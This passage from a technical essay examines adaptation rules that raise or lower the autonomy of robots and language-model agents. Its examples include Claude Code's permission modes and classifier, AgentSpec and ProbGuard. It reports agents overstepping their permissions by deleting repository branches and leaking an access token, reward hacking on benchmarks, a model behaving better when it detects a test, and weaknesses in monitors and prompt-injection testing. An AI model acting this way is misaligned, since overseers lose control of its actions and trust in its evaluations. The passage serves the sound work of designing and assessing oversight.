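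The weakest premise is the estimate that 25% of encounters are collision courses. This is easy to miss in the table of evidence, because the last claim rests on hundreds of checks while the traffic estimate is one number from a simulated example. With the 52% share in Fan and Lin's second dataset and a miss rate of exactly 19%, the robot would collide on about 12.9% of its moves. The controller would still leave the network in control, even if its bound on the miss rate were up to date and correct.

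Even with the network's good starting record, its true miss rate could be at the upper bound of 8%. Collisions would then exceed the operator's limit once about 47% of encounters were collision courses. The designers could have the monitor count collision courses as well as misses, and make the guard depend on both. Or they could set the threshold for the busiest traffic they expect, although the network would then need more evidence before it could enter model mode.

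Every demotion depends on the proximity sensor, which the arithmetic treats as perfect. A certifier would want test results for dark, low or reflective obstacles before accepting that clear-only mode causes no collisions. Because detection takes time, the robot may exceed the 5% limit for a while before the controller reacts, so the operator has to specify the period over which the limit applies.

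### Assurance cases that change during operation

An assurance case written before a robot enters service becomes inaccurate if the traffic changes. Abeywickrama and colleagues, whose nuclear inspection robot slows down or halts as radiation rises, propose connecting the case to the running system. They attach a monitor to each claim that depends on an uncertain assumption. The software marks the claim as reopened if the assumption fails or confidence in the claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95.

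Engineers then work out which other claims the problem affects. Each claim includes an estimate of the work needed to produce new evidence, so they can repeat a quick calculation at once and plan a longer review for claims that need more. If the share of collision courses rose in the warehouse, they would reopen the second claim in the table, even though the network and the code had not changed.

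So far the group have built only the part that works during design. When an engineer saves a changed set of properties, their program reruns the calculations in a model checker and regenerates the matching part of the argument. Engineers still have to add the links to monitors and update results from the group's other verification tool by hand. The updates during operation are future work. The idea has some support from NASA, since Brat and Pai recommend that the system also monitor the assurance argument where possible.

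One objection is that the updating software would then need assurance too. The formula mentioned earlier did not require what its description said it did. If a program copied such a description into the argument and marked the result as true, the assurance case would contain a guarantee that nobody had proved. It would also look up to date, so a reviewer might be less likely to check it.

How serious this is depends on what the software can do. If it only sends reports to engineers, they can check a reopened claim before acting on it, although they may never learn of a claim that the software wrongly left closed. If the status of a claim also changes the robot's mode, the software is part of the safety monitor. ASTM's approach would then require it to have the same level of assurance as the other components around the model, which would be difficult to achieve for a program that edits arguments.

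Designers can reduce the burden by letting the software reopen claims but not close them. The software can then demote the model by reopening a claim, but a person must review the new evidence before the model is promoted. A false alarm slows the robot somewhat, and no error in the updating software can give the model more autonomy than the fixed rule allows. The fixed rule still has to be safe without the updates, because the software might fail to reopen a claim when it should.

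## Rules for language-model agents

Certifiers can assess the warehouse robot's rule because the robot has a simple fallback and a measurable miss rate. An agent built on a language model often has neither. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result and chooses the next action. Some agents write software, and others use websites, transfer money or direct household robots. Designers can still define modes, guards and a transition table for such agents, but they can't calculate a last safe moment as they could for the drone.

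### No braking distance

The drone's controller had to switch at a gap of 50 m. A coding agent has no similar gap to measure before it deletes a database, because no equation of motion predicts the deletion. The agent may be one command away from the deletion for a whole session, so the guard has to check each action before it runs.

Some actions are also impossible to undo. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps a log of incidents in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Nobody can make a leaked token secret again, though someone may still have a copy of a deleted branch. Designers can create some of the margin that the drone gets from physics, for instance by making the agent copy files before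 deleting them or by delaying outgoing messages. A state is then recoverable as long as the copy exists and can be restored.

A fallback is harder to find for a coding agent than for a robot. In clear-only mode the warehouse robot still delivers its goods, though more slowly. Zheng and colleagues likewise pair language models in physical systems with a monitor and a verified safe controller. But no simple, verified program can finish writing a payment system, so a coding agent's fallback is usually to stop or to ask a person. Stopping can also do harm, because a half-finished change to a database may be worse than either the old version or the finished one.

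Reliability also varies with the type and length of the task. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) gave hazardous instructions to a simulated household agent. Without safety rules, it carried out 79% of those likely to break or drop something but none of those likely to cause liquid damage, so an average over all hazards would not describe either group. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, an agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks without an error, 37% of 100-step tasks and under 1% of 500-step tasks.

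### Permission modes in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a program's files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing, and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands approved by an automatic check if auto mode is available |
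| Auto | Everything, with background safety checks |
| Don't ask | Only tools approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Everything, with a few exceptions |

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews most commands and network operations before they run. It blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the user's request.

Users usually choose the mode themselves, which is not an adaptation rule. But one switch is automatic. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company announced that continually blocked actions would "eventually" lead to a question to the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the exact thresholds, which users cannot change: three blocks in a row, or 20 in total. Written as a transition table, the rule is:

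| Current mode | Guard | Next mode | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | Classifier blocks an action, below both thresholds | Auto | Give the agent the reason |
| Auto | Third block in a row or twentieth in total, and the session can ask a person | Prompting | Ask the person |
| Auto | Same, but the session has no way to ask | Auto | Block the action and keep working |
| Prompting | Person approves the action | Auto | Run the action |

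The threshold of three blocks in a row mainly detects an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier blocks, while false alarms alone can reach the threshold of 20 total blocks in a long session. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, three wrong blocks in a row would occur about once in a million reviewed actions, but the total would reach 20 after about 2,000.

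The promotion in the last row needs very little evidence. ASTM's first standard treated repeated use of a fallback as a possible sign that the model was not working. Anthropic instead says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If that is right, the person is choosing between two models' conflicting outputs, and an immediate return to auto mode makes sense. But if the agent was at fault, one approval is weak evidence about its next action.

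The third row is the most questionable because the rule has no demotion for runs without a person, where one would be most useful. The blocked action still doesn't run, but an agent that has met the threshold can go on trying other actions. Stopping the agent would be safer, although a few false alarms could then waste a night's work.

Claude Code handles a missing monitor more cautiously. Under server-side review, it denies any action on which the server returns no verdict, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. If the user changes mode while a check is running, Claude Code discards any verdict that the new mode would not have requested, so that an approval given under one mode's rules does not take effect under another's.

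### Fixed limits and the classifier

The classifier is itself a language model, so Claude Code applies fixed rules first. Its order is roughly as follows:

1. Apply the user's or organisation's explicit rules to allow an action, deny it or ask about it.
2. Allow reading, and edits in the working directory, apart from protected files.
3. Send most remaining actions to the classifier.

The order of the checks matters when a limit must hold every time. Anthropic warns that the classifier's own rules are not a hard boundary, because a developer can add an exception that overrides some of the organisation's blocks. A deny rule in the organisation's managed settings takes effect before the classifier, and no such exception can override it. A user can also set a limit by typing "don't push", which tells the agent not to upload its changes. The classifier reads this instruction from the conversation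 at each check, but the instruction may disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. The agent could then regain permission to push without anyone deciding to restore it.

Some explicit rules would make the classifier ineffective. For example, a rule that allows every Python command allows almost anything, because Python can delete files and open network connections. Claude Code therefore suspends such broad permissions when it enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves.

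Before a command that could discard unsaved work in the repository, Claude Code also checks whether there is any such work and passes the result to the classifier, because the same command can be harmless in one state and destructive in another. This check is similar to the drone's distance measurement. The classifier blocks a command that would delete the folder a variable refers to if the conversation doesn't show the variable's value. Here an unknown value reduces autonomy, as a missing bound does for the warehouse robot.

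A monitor should not fail for the same reasons as the model it monitors. Claude Code leaves tool results out of its requests to its classifier, so a malicious web page that misleads the agent cannot directly mislead the classifier as well. But if the usual classifier model is unavailable, Claude Code normally replaces it with the model running the session. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that a second model often shares the first one's training lineage and blind spots. The risk of shared blind spots is presumably greater when both are the same model.

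### Is a person a safer fallback?

Demotion in Claude Code hands decisions to a person, which helps only if people notice dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

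People rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Of the 116 that the classifier let through, people caught only six. The share of commands that people caught also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These are the company's own figures, published to support its product, and the testers were not risking their own code. The result may also be too pessimistic for a prompt that follows three blocks. Claude Code users approve 97% of ordinary prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they may look more carefully at an unusual prompt.

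Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Even so, the evidence is strong enough to question the assumption behind many adaptation rules that a mode with less autonomy is always safer. A demotion that replaces the classifier with someone who has already answered 50 prompts may make the system worse. Adding the person to the classifier would hardly have helped in this test either, since the two together caught 89.6% of the commands. A person is likely to be more useful for a few decisions that need information the classifier lacks.

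The classifier also needs a limit on retries, for the same reason as the drone's checker. If the classifier's errors are independent, it would approve at least one of three dangerous proposals about 30% of the time.

### A rule language for agents

Claude Code's rules belong to one product. AgentSpec is a more general language in which users write rules for different agents. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the condition that must hold) and an enforcement (what happens next). One example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

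```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The agent has to ask the user before any transfer to someone outside the family. Other enforcements stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or make the language model re-evaluate its plan.

Wang and colleagues tested 25 handwritten rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions. By the paper's counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Another 58 programs, in two categories, didn't contain the requested fault. Without those two categories, the rules flagged about 91%. The researchers, acting as users, then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they considered them harmless. They analysed each case carefully, which ordinary users answering dozens of prompts may not do.

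For the household agent, the AgentSpec rules prevented every hazardous task in the test, and completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. All eight traffic scenarios for a self-driving system also ended without a violation. But the researchers initially wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the perfect scores are stronger evidence that AgentSpec can express these rules than that the rules would catch an unexpected hazard.

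Writing such rules takes work, so the researchers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write some. The results were mixed:

- For risky code, its rules caught 87.3% of new cases. They sometimes recognised only the files named in the examples and missed similar ones.
- For the household agent, the paper gives a recall of 71%, so the rules missed about 29% of unsafe cases. One rule banned pouring altogether, including watering a plant.
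- For driving, the rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. One made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

(The paper also gives 95.6% for the household agent, once as precision and once as the share of risky cases stopped. The second reading is hard to reconcile with a recall of 71%.)

AgentSpec checks a rule in a few milliseconds, while the agents take many seconds per task, so speed is not a problem. A more serious weakness is that the agent carries out its action when no rule applies. This is the opposite of the cautious default that suits a transition table with gaps. Designers could pair AgentSpec with a short list of permitted actions and block everything else, but that would restrict an agent that is useful because it can handle unexpected tasks.

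The transfer rule is also not an adaptation rule, because it treats reliable and unreliable models alike. But a check can read the agent's earlier actions, so designers could write one that counts recent violations and requires approval after the third.

### Predicting a violation

A rule that tests only the next action can miss a danger that builds up slowly. For example, a household agent may start a fire by turning on the stove and then leaving the kitchen to collect a parcel, though each action is harmless on its own. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain to predict such problems.

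ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination of these facts to another. For example, the stove was on after 31 of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, agent in kitchen", a probability of 16.8%. During operation, a model checker calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. ProbGuard intervenes if this probability is below a threshold, for example if it is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9.

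It can either stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's instructions and let it reconsider. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 68 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 60 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 52 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 26 |
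| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 25 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 29 |

The strictest stopping rule prevents most unsafe runs, largely because it keeps most tasks from finishing. A warning at the same threshold lets more than four times as many tasks finish, with only slightly more unsafe runs per completed task. The warning comes closest to a fallback that can complete the task, but it relies on the model that caused the problem to correct it. Nobody has verified that the model will do so, and about one run in seven was still unsafe.

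The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on the safe runs and gave up to 15.8 seconds' warning of a violation. But in one collision scenario the warning came only 0.34 seconds ahead, and in one red-light scenario 0.01 seconds. The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 100%, so an alarm did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

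The chains are also based on little data, with only 30 recorded runs per task or scenario. To get within ten percentage points of the true probability with 95% confidence, the researchers would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, even under the weaker of the paper's two guarantees. For the household agent, the stronger guarantee requires between 530 and 100,000 runs. Such a guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant about the past. If the agent behaves differently after two failed attempts, a chain that doesn't record failures will give the wrong risk. An agent with a new language model may also move between states differently, so engineers would have to record new runs whenever they replace the model.

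### How much autonomy people grant

People adjust an agent's autonomy even without a written rule. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code before auto mode existed, when the default was to approve each action by hand. According to an anonymous summary on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically about 20% of the time, and users with at least 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

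But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* links the interruptions to complex tasks and to moments when something seems unusual. These users seem to have moved from approving actions to supervising them. This resembles a competence-aware system moving up a level of autonomy, except that the person is learning rather than the system.

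The rise in automatic approval may have causes other than the agent's reliability. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that some users may simply be adjusting the settings to preferences they already had. Disappointed users may also have left before their 750th session. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and users probably did not make a separate judgement of reliability before each one.

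In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. This raised the agent's autonomy for many users at once, based on the company's own tests. Later usage figures will be even harder to interpret, because users who keep the default now give the agent more autonomy instead of less.

### Why a reliability figure is hard to fix

A guard based on reliability needs a number, and for agents that number can depend heavily on how reliability is scored. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust.

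The largest is about 24 times the smallest, and even that understates the problem for a guard, because an operator will rarely accept a 50% failure rate. Suppose the chance of failure per hour of task length is constant. The longest task with a 99% chance of success is then about 1.45% of the time horizon:

| Time horizon | Longest task with 99% success |
|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 10 minutes |
| 71 hours | 1 hour |
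| 270 hours | 3.9 hours |

A rule that let the agent work alone on tasks of up to two hours would be far too permissive under two of the scorings and conservative under the third. An autonomy controller should probably count cheating as failure, because a program that passes by exploiting a fault in its test doesn't do what the user needs, and because the cheating is itself a reason to restrict the agent.

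The Greek Courier notes that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model works, so it also isn't a safe running time. An agent might take 20 minutes to do a task that takes a person five hours, so a guard that only limited running time would hardly restrict it.

Large test counts can also be misleading when the tests are not independent. In July 2026, the company Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could take control of an agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. If the attempts are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. If the ten repeats of a scenario always give the same result, there are only 72 independent cases, and the bound is about 4%.

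A more basic problem arises if a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose it detects 80% of test tasks and breaks no rules in those, but breaks a rule in 5% of the rest and in 5% of real tasks. The expected violation rate in testing is then 1%. After 3,000 tests with 30 violations, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.4%, so the model would pass a guard with a limit of 2% and be promoted, even though its violation rate in real tasks is 5%. More tests would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate near 1%.

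Designers can reduce this error by counting violations in a sample of real work. They can also hide tests inside ordinary sessions, as Anthropic did with its human testers. Both methods require someone to judge correctly whether each action was acceptable. Real work provides better evidence for a demotion, but a new model has no record of real work when it first needs permission.

Every replacement therefore raises the question of which measurements still apply. Claude Code makes auto mode unavailable on certain older models, but this simple guard checks only which model is running, not how well it has performed recently. The monitor also changes, and even a clear improvement can invalidate part of an earlier result. Anthropic improved its classifier after attacks designed by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half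 of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

### When a company demotes its own model

An organisation can also act as the autonomy controller. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had suspended internal use of a model designed for long tasks and later restored limited access with monitoring. The suspension demoted the model to a mode with no permissions, and the restoration partially promoted it to a mode similar to the warehouse robot's probation mode.

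These steps amount to an adaptation rule only if the company wrote down the triggers beforehand. A suspension decided after an incident may be entirely sensible, but it doesn't tell staff which incident will cause the next one. The condition for return matters even more, because a company that needs the model for its own work has a reason to accept weak evidence. A written rule for such a company could look like this:

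| Current access | Guard | Next access |
|---|---|---|
| General internal use | Reviewers confirm one serious action outside the model's permissions | Suspended |
| Suspended | Engineers have found the cause, and the new monitor detects the recorded incident and variations of it | Limited and monitored |
| Limited and monitored | Reviewers confirm another such action, or the monitor fails | Suspended |
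| Limited and monitored | 300 varied long tasks without such an action, all reviewed | General internal use |

If the 300 tasks are independent and resemble later work, they would show with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of tasks contain a serious violation. For a model that runs thousands of tasks a day, 1% would still be far too high. The company would need a stricter limit, or would have to keep the monitoring permanently and let "general use" mean only a wider choice of tasks.

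The company also has to be able to carry out the demotion quickly. Anthropic can turn off Claude Code's auto mode from its servers. Once a session receives the off setting, auto mode stays off until the session ends, which prevents rapid switching within the session. But a command the agent has already started may keep running, so a complete rule also has to specify who stops it and checks what it has changed.
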